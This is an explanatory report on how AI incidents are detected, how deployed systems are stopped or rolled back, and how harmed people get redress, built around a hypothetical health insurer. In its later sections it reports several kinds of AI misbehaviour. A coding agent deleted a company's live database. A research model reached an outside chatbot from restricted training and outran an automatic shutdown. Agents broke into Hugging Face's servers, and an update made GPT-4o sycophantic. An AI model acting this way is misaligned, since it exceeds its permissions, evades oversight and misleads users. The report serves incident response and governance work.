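Large companies seem to hear about some of their AI incidents. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Of those organisations, 40% had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some of the others may not have needed to, since a company can sometimes respond to an incident by repairing one system without changing its general policy.

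### Whether monitoring makes organisations more compliant

Mumtaz and colleagues examined whether organisations that monitored their systems also met their other duties more often, which would strengthen the case for all this work. They scored each of their 480 public incidents for evidence of post-market monitoring, which Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. Of the 24 incidents that organisations had detected internally, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders had brought to light. They conclude that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly contributes to it.

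The comparison cannot show that monitoring causes compliance, because the compliance score depended partly on how an incident was detected. The score combined the detection method with a search of the incident reports for words about monitoring, so an incident caught by an organisation's own monitoring already counted as evidence of monitoring. This made a large gap between the two groups almost inevitable. A statistical test showed that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but such a test cannot correct for the overlap between the detection method and the score.

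The data also leave out incidents that companies resolved privately, and nobody knows how many of those companies would have had good records. Mumtaz and colleagues point out that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run, in which case good management could explain both the monitoring and the compliance.

A low score also does not mean that a company broke the law, because the incidents date from 2020 onwards and the EU adopted the Act only in 2024.

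Mumtaz and colleagues made a similar comparison using NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). They found high or moderate alignment in 95.8% of internally detected incidents and 58.1% of the others. This score also included evidence of monitoring, so the comparison is partly circular too. The study's labels for the framework's sections do not match NIST's text.

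| Section | Label in the study | Subject in NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Prioritising, responding to and managing risks |
| MANAGE 2 | Risk response | Strategies to increase benefits and reduce harm |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks and benefits from third parties |
| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Documenting and monitoring risk treatments, including response, recovery and communication |
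| GOVERN 4 | Accountability | A culture that considers and communicates risk |

NIST puts monitoring after deployment under MANAGE 4, where it also mentions appeals, overrides and decommissioning. It puts accountability structures under GOVERN 2. The study's counts may still be useful if readers ignore the labels. For example, its 57.5% for MANAGE 4 is the share of incidents in which an organisation recalled, suspended or removed a system, not the share that satisfied everything in that section.

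A fairer study would include incidents from companies' private files and would not tell the people scoring compliance how each incident was discovered. Better still, an insurer with many branches could introduce sampled reviews at a randomly chosen half of them and plant the same test errors at every branch. If the branches with reviews found the errors sooner, the reviews would probably be the reason.

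## What the provider and outsiders can detect

A provider can detect faults that are too faint for any one customer to notice. Suppose the vendor also serves 100 small insurers, each of which receives 50 requests a day and refuses five. The update adds one wrong refusal a day at each of them, the same share of requests as at the large insurer. An alarm set at 13 refusals a day would go off falsely at a small insurer about once in 1,000 days, but would take more than six months on average to detect the update. The vendor can add up the refusals at all 100 insurers, which rise from 500 a day to 600. An alarm set at 567 would go off falsely about as rarely and would have a 93% chance of detecting the update on the first day.

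A flu season could also raise refusals at every insurer at once. The vendor can rule this out by giving the new version to 50 insurers chosen at random. Over a week, those insurers would refuse about 2,100 requests and the other 50 about 1,750. Flu would affect both groups, so the difference would have to come from the new version. An insurer that runs one version at a time can't make this comparison.

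But the vendor would need the insurers' case files or review results to know whether the extra refusals were wrong.

A developer that publishes a model's weights may see even less, because anyone can run the model on their own computers and none of that traffic reaches the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, not just developers.

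### How providers monitor use

Providers usually monitor in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check requests and answers in real time, and slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine the exchanges that the fast ones flag. The provider also periodically analyses logs from many users together to look for failures that the real-time checks cannot detect.

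The slower review is necessary because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A fast classifier that flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones will flag 950 harmful and about 100,000 harmless exchanges, far too many for people to read. If a slower classifier then checks the flagged exchanges, and it has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently of the first, about 900 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges will remain flagged.

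The classifiers mostly detect content that breaks the provider's rules, such as instructions for making a weapon. A letter that wrongly refuses a hip operation is polite and looks harmless, so the fast classifier does not flag it or pass it to the slower one. The log analysis could reveal the rise in refusals only if somebody had decided to count them. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends watching for unusual outputs, shifts in the classifiers' confidence and sudden increases in user reports, because standard security monitoring does not capture unexpected behaviour after an update.

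Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough this monitoring is. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs. The other five made only vague or general commitments, although they may do more internally than they publish.

### Three faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a provider's monitoring can fail. Three faults in the computers and software that run Claude made its answers worse for some users in August and early September.

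| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Began deploying a fix on 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Reversed the change on 4 September for the model Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3; also reversed it for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

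At first, the routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the incident.

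A fault can affect a small share of requests and still reach many users. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 100 messages has a 55% chance of getting at least one bad answer. In this case the chances were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than average.

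Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. For example, if a model normally answers 90% of a 1,000-question test correctly, chance typically moves its score by about one percentage point. A fault that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower the score by only about 0.7 points, so it could go unnoticed. Larger tests would reduce this noise, but no test can detect a routing error if its questions all go to the right servers. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

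Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore had trouble examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The same rules protect people who tell Claude about their illnesses or their employers' secrets. Users can partly resolve this conflict by submitting bad answers as feedback, which engineers are allowed to read.

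User complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because complaints kept increasing. When they jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect the jump with that day's change to the servers. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Specific examples later helped engineers separate the faults, and complaints about the model Opus 3 led Anthropic to reverse the compiler change for that model too. Users were good at noticing problems, but finding the causes required records that only Anthropic had.

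### Similar failures in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it made three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that led to worse results:

- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.
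- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which harmed the quality of the code.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to be brief lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers use.

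*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. Some users cancelled their subscriptions before the explanation or soon after it, and some did not trust it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic denies ever degrading its models intentionally. Outsiders can document bad answers, but they usually cannot tell a bug from a deliberate cut in quality.

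### How often people notice before monitors do

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services. In the company's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%, and automated monitors caught the rest.

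The people who reported incidents included Microsoft engineers and customers, so outsiders found less than 38.3% of incidents. Chen and colleagues point out that almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that Microsoft had adapted many of the services' monitors from other kinds of service. Better monitors may since have reduced the share of incidents that people report.

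False alarms made up 6.6% of reports from people and 11.0% of alerts from monitors, but the reports from people took longer to deal with. A monitor's alert often identifies the failing service and links to a repair guide, whereas a customer may know only that the answers have become strange. Staff had to transfer 14.3% of human-reported incidents to a different team, compared with 9.3% of those from monitors.

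The study provides little evidence about harms like wrong refusals. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 85.5% were failed deployments or slow or unavailable services. Only 14.5% involved bad answers or faulty content filters, and users often had to report these because the service appeared to be working normally. The records also omit any fault that nobody at Microsoft learned about.

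### How outside reports reach a provider

A user can press a feedback button, but an affected person often has no account and may not know who the provider is. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover her operation will complain to the insurer, and the provider learns of the complaint only if the insurer passes it on. She could also go to a regulator, a journalist or a public incident database. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people without technical knowledge report AI incidents.

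Journalists can collect cases from people who don't know about one another, and publicity puts pressure on a company that has ignored complaints. But journalists choose stories that interest their readers, so a fault that delays a few operations at each of 100 insurers might never make the news. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

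Researchers who test a system may find a flaw before it harms anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can therefore exist without an incident. If a researcher found that the vendor's model misread a common phrase in insurance policies, the misreading would be a flaw even if no patient had yet made a request involving that phrase.

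Many researchers do not know where to send such a finding. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and most asked for the model's name but not for details a developer might need to reproduce the flaw, such as the model's version or how the reporter had accessed it.

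### Passing one report to every affected provider

Suppose three vendors use the model that misreads the phrase. If the researcher tells only one, the other two may go on refusing treatments. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. The researcher therefore has to find every affected company and fill in a separate form for each.

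Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The reporter fills in one form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The software produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, such as the developers of the affected models, security agencies and incident databases. The reporter decides which of them receive it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which coordination centres forward reports by subject. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

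Both papers also support a safe harbour, which is legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Without one, a researcher who breaks a provider's terms of use to demonstrate a flaw risks being sued or losing their account. Some companies already offer this protection, and Sidhu and colleagues report that Cohere, an AI developer, promises it for legitimate research in its disclosure policy. But a company can only promise not to take action itself, and cannot authorise tests on another company's system or exempt anyone from criminal law.

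### Arguments against wider sharing

Easier reporting could overwhelm the recipients. If 500 people report the same flaw and each report goes to ten providers, the providers receive 5,000 reports about one problem. A standard format would let software group the duplicates, but someone would still have to check whether the flaw was real. Reporters also want short forms, while the engineers who read the reports want details. FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both by including only the questions that fit the type of flaw, though Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will still need to ask for more detail.

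Sharing can also expose unfixed flaws. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of reports would attract attackers. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, but every recipient has a copy that could leak. The risk of a leak is a good reason to limit who receives a report about a security weakness until the affected providers have had time to fix it. It is a much weaker reason to keep the misread phrase secret, because that flaw gives an attacker little to exploit. Patients would benefit from hearing about it early, because they could then challenge their refusals.

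Smaller companies may struggle to connect their systems to a shared network, and competitors may not want to help one another. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped to improve the form. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave measuring its effects to future work.

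### What Article 72 requires of providers

The European Commission's *Article 72* text requires the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act to do more than wait for such reports. The provider must set up and document a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. It must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

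The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in its technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, three months before the high-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III. A financial institution that provides certain high-risk systems may build these elements into the monitoring it already does under financial services law, if the protection is equivalent.

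Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The article does not specify what deployers must send, and it excludes the sensitive operational data of police and other law enforcement authorities. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and "where relevant, inform providers". If the insurer's system were high-risk, the vendor could use those instructions to ask for details such as how many refusals staff had reviewed and how many were wrong.

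If each of the 100 small insurers reviewed one randomly chosen refusal a day and told the vendor the model version and whether the refusal was correct, the vendor would have 100 reviewed refusals a day. It could then detect the update in about a day, as quickly as the large insurer could by reviewing 100 refusals itself. The insurers would not have to share any medical records.

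## How a deployed system is stopped, restricted or rolled back

Detecting the faulty update does not help patients until someone stops it. The insurer and the vendor can switch off the whole system, but they also have several narrower options.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options for frontier models into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting its uses, and shutting it down. The table below orders measures by how much they stop, from least to most. It includes human approval and rollback (returning to an earlier version), which the paper does not list as separate measures.

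| Measure | At the insurer | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a user | A clerk who misuses the system loses access | Insurer or vendor |
| Remove a tool or permission | The system can still read policies but can no longer send letters | Insurer or vendor |
| Require human approval | A clerk confirms every refusal before the letter goes out | Insurer, if the system allows it |
| Limit a use | The system stops deciding hip operations but handles everything else | Insurer or vendor |
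| Roll back a version | The system uses the model from before the update | Vendor, while the developer keeps the old model running |
| Suspend the system | Staff decide what they can by hand | Insurer or vendor |
| Withdraw the model | The developer's customers all lose access to the model | Developer |

Limits on how often people can use a model suit harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. They would not help the insurer much. If the system were limited to 1,000 requests a day, wrong refusals would fall from 60 to 30, but staff would have to decide the other 1,000 and could manage only half.

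Companies can combine measures. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers people using its model to destabilise a small country. The developer reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past a developer's filters. The developer considers keeping its approved customers connected, but removes all access because it decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

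### What has changed since 2023

AI agents now hold passwords and act on other companies' systems, so stopping them in one place may not be enough. Perez argues that an agent's activity can continue elsewhere, and that a capable system may get around an attempt to halt it. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face stopped the break-in there without knowing where it came from, but could not stop the evaluation runs behind it.

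Governments have also begun to order providers to suspend access to models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Blocking groups of users is one of the options O'Brien and colleagues list, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing the safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

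A company that has not built a way to stop only part of its system may have to stop all of it. The insurer, for example, would have to stop automated approvals as well as refusals if its system could not separate the two.

### What a stop needs in order to work

Stopping a deployed system effectively requires someone with the authority to order the stop, a technical means of carrying it out, a fallback for doing the work in the meantime, and a way to handle actions already under way.

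Authority is useful only if the person who has it is available and knows when to use it. Perez describes how a man fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Any rider could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without doing so, and he died ten days later. The insurer should therefore name a person and a deputy who must act, and decide beforehand what evidence is enough for them to act. "Stop automatic refusals if 19 of 100 reviewed refusals are wrong" is easier to follow than "stop the system if it becomes unsafe".

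Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents, under rules fixed in advance, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. No one stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. In those where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to act, for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Like other counts of known incidents, this one probably misses many faults that someone stopped quickly.

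Stopping a system does not recall the decisions it has already made, so actions already under way need separate attention. After the update, the insurer's system makes about 30 refusals an hour. If the working day starts at nine and the insurer stops the system at three, the system has made about 180 refusals that day, of which about 45 are wrong. An insurer that posts its letters in the evening can still hold all of them, but one that emails each letter immediately has already sent them.

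An agent may also be stopped between two steps that belong together. Suppose it is moving a patient's operation to another hospital and has cancelled the old booking but not made the new one. If the insurer stops it then, the patient has no booking. The software should either make the new booking or restore the old one before it halts.

### How much work the staff can take over

The table compares the insurer's options after the update, given that its staff can decide 500 requests a day. It assumes that the system's approvals are sound and that staff never wrongly refuse a request.

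| Response | Cases for staff per day | Wrong refusals reaching patients if staff catch them all | Wrong refusals reaching patients if staff catch half | Requests left undecided per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Staff check every refusal | 240 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Rollback | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Rollback, and staff check every refusal | 200 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Switch the system off | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

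Staff have time to check all 240 refusals, but if they catch only half of the errors, a rollback alone would protect more patients. The two measures work best together because the insurer can start checking refusals the same morning, while a rollback has to wait for the vendor.

Switching the system off leaves 25 requests undecided for every wrong refusal it prevents. Switching it off therefore does less harm than leaving it running unchanged only if an undecided request does, on average, less than one twenty-fifth of the harm of a wrong refusal. That might be true for a few hours, but it becomes less likely as patients wait longer. After a five-day stop, staff would need another 15 days to clear the backlog by hand, even if the repaired system handled all new requests.

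Switching the system off completely can still be right. If it started sending patients one another's diagnoses, checking refusals would not help, so the insurer would have to switch it off and give its staff the most urgent requests first. If 300 of the 2,000 daily requests were urgent, staff could decide all of those and 200 others. They would need a simple way to recognise urgent cases without the system, such as a box that doctors tick on the form.

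Fallback capacity can also shrink, because an insurer that trusts its system for several years may cut the staff who once did the work. If the remaining staff could decide only 100 requests a day, checking only the refusals would still leave 140 refusals waiting each day.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI used a quick, partial measure while it prepared a complete one. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence:

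- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to release the update, and it finished on Friday.
- By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced it that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
- On Monday, it began to return to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

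Changing the instructions left the altered model in place but reached users sooner than a rollback could. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a day's difference affected many conversations. The insurer's vendor could similarly instruct the system to pass unclear cases to staff until the old model was running again.

OpenAI could roll back its update because it still had the previous version and controlled the service its users relied on. A rollback is harder if the developer has retired the old model, and rolling back also removes any improvements that came with the update. The customer also has to know about the update. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced its update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

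### A deletion that took nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

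Nobody could reasonably have been expected to notice the command, understand it and intervene in that time. Stopping the agent might not have helped, because it had sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, and Railway's software then carried out the deletion.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation of the incident. The agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to those deletions too.

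Railway eventually recovered the data, but by then PocketOS's founder had spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

A narrower token or a rule requiring human approval for deletions could have prevented this, but only if someone had set it up beforehand. The delay gives people time to stop an action the agent has already taken. The insurer could hold every refusal letter for a day before sending it. Refused patients would hear a day later, but if staff found a fault in that time, they could withdraw the letters before anyone acted on them.

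### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI described a system for stopping its training and evaluation runs. An earlier mechanism had failed on 20 September, when a research model contacted an external chatbot from a training environment with restricted internet access. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

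The new system connects all the computing jobs in which OpenAI's research models produce output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if it fails itself.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something has decided to intervene. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that OpenAI announced in August. Monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then had to pause the run unless they established within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both steps took the full time, the run would stop about an hour after detection. PocketOS's database was gone after nine seconds, so a 35-second stop would have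 been too late even if the decision to intervene had been immediate.

Stopping everything when the control system fails makes sense in research, where an interrupted run mostly wastes time and computing power. At the insurer, the same default would leave 1,500 requests undecided on any day the control system broke down. Holding the refusals and letting the approvals continue would be better.

### Whether a provider should be able to stop a customer's system

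OpenAI's system covers its own research. A provider's power to halt its customers' systems in the same way would be much more controversial.

The main argument for this power is speed. If 1,000 insurers use the vendor's system and each issues 40 extra wrong refusals a day, the vendor could reverse the update everywhere on the same day. If it can only send a warning, and the insurers take three days on average to act, patients will receive 120,000 extra wrong refusals. Some insurers may also delay because wrong refusals save them money. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models and use contracts to establish their right to restrict it.

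One objection to suspending a system is that customers may be unable to work without it. If each of the vendor's 1,000 insurers had as many staff as the one in the example, suspending the system at all of them would leave 1.5 million requests a day undecided to prevent 60,000 wrong refusals. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They also expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depend on them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many others had built anything on them.

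This objection applies much less to a rollback. The insurers would return to a version they had already used, and nobody would have to wait for a decision. The vendor therefore has a much stronger claim to the power to undo its own update than to suspend the whole service, especially as it doesn't know how many staff each insurer has.

A provider can also shut down a working system by mistake. Suppose the vendor sets a separate alarm for each of the 1,000 insurers, and each alarm goes off falsely once in 1,000 days on average. If every alarm automatically suspended the system for that insurer, an average of one insurer a day would lose it because of a false alarm.

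Some cloud shutdowns have been mistaken or disputed. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's data, and the fund avoided losing everything only because it had a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google took Railway offline by blocking its account, according to an update to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). Neither case involved an AI fault, but an insurer that depends on one vendor could lose its data or access in the same way.

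A government can also stop a system through its provider. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm, but its customers still lost access. Clear rules for restoring service would limit the damage from a wrongful stop, but Perez examined 40 governance instruments and found none that fully explained when a system may resume operation.

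O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are largely unenforceable once a model is openly released for anyone to download. The developer can stop offering the download but cannot disable existing copies. The insurer's vendor can still stop such a model if it runs the model on its own servers, but if the insurer runs it, only the insurer can stop it. Running the model itself protects the insurer from a wrongful shutdown, but leaves patients dependent on the insurer's willingness to act. Giving providers strong shutdown powers could also lead the customers who most need supervision to switch to open models.

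### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some customers regard a supplier's control over its model as a danger in itself. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed about how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise that it would not use the model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude under a 2018 procurement security law.

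In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Being able to switch off a model is one form of such influence. A commander who relies on a model during an operation has reason to worry that its supplier could disable or change it, whatever the supplier intends.

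Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the government could simply not buy its model if it didn't meet the government's needs. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful, calling the government's actions retaliation that violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order*, 2026). The Pentagon had continued to seek a contract with Anthropic immediately afterwards, which the judge considered inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". The two courts examined different designations under different laws, so the San Francisco ruling did not decide the appeal. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

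The appeals ruling does not establish that Anthropic would have disabled Claude during a military operation, or that provider control is too risky for customers in general. A sudden stop would be less dangerous for an insurer than for an army, and the insurer's patients have more to gain from a vendor that can quickly undo a faulty update. A customer that cannot accept the risk of provider control could ask to run its own fixed copy of the model, but it would then have to install every correction itself.

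### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system to act. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

Under the Act, withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it would not by itself stop the copy the insurer already uses. Recall means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The Act does not require the vendor to be able to switch the system off remotely, so the vendor could ask the insurer to do it.

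Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend a system and report it if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no one has breached the Act. The provider's duty under Article 20 begins with non-compliance, but if the provider learns that the system presents such a risk, it must also immediately investigate the causes with any deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities.

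Once these duties apply, Article 26(5) will require an insurer whose high-risk system may present a risk to suspend "the use of that system". Read strictly, this means switching the system off completely. The insurer could argue that sending all refusals to staff suspends the dangerous use and protects patients better. The article does not mention partial suspension, so when the insurer reports the risk, it would be wise to ask the authority whether this is enough.

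Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that such requirements rarely specify who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. Only seven of the 40 instruments he examined contain binding requirements on stopping a system. The US Congress has created no general power to halt a dangerous AI system, and state AI laws instead impose duties such as reporting and assessment.

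## Correcting the system and compensating the people harmed

Once the insurer has stopped the wrong refusals, it still has to take corrective action to keep the fault from coming back, and give redress to the patients the system has already refused. It can do either without the other. If the vendor repairs the model but nobody reopens the old files, future patients are safer, but those already refused still have no treatment. A patient whose hip operation the insurer pays for after she appeals has redress, but if the insurer leaves the model alone, the system may refuse the next patient like her.

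An organisation may agree to correct a system but refuse to compensate the person it harmed, or it may keep using a system after people have successfully challenged its decisions. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after their trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Air Canada said it would update the chatbot but refused the refund. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically. A tribunal repeatedly rejected the scheme's method when people challenged their debts, but the government kept using it against others, according to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

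### Forms of redress

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which are not legally binding, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. This would include the vendor as well as the insurer. The commentary reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 25* lists the forms a remedy can take.

| Form | Example at the insurer |
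|---|---|
| Apology | The insurer tells the patient that it was wrong to refuse her request |
| Restitution | It approves the operation, or refunds a patient who paid for her own |
| Rehabilitation | It pays for physiotherapy that a patient needs because she had to wait |
| Compensation, financial or otherwise | It pays for lost wages, or arranges an earlier appointment |
| Punitive sanctions | A regulator fines the insurer |
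| Injunctions and guarantees of non-repetition | A court orders the insurer to have a person check every refusal, or the insurer commits to doing so |

The last form overlaps with corrective action. A fine may deter the insurer from repeating the mistake, but the money normally goes to the state rather than the patient.

BSR (2021), a consultancy on responsible business, describes restitution as restoring what a person has lost, as far as possible, and suggests it can be more effective than compensation. This is true for a patient still waiting for her hip operation. If her hip has deteriorated beyond repair, approving the original operation no longer helps, and she needs rehabilitation and compensation instead.

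### What makes a complaints process effective

The Guiding Principles also set out criteria for complaints processes. The people a process serves should trust it, know about it and be able to use it. They should know its steps and roughly how long each will take, have fair access to information and advice, and hear how their case is progressing. Outcomes should respect human rights, and the organisation should learn from complaints. If a company runs the process itself, it should consult the people likely to use it and try to settle complaints through dialogue.

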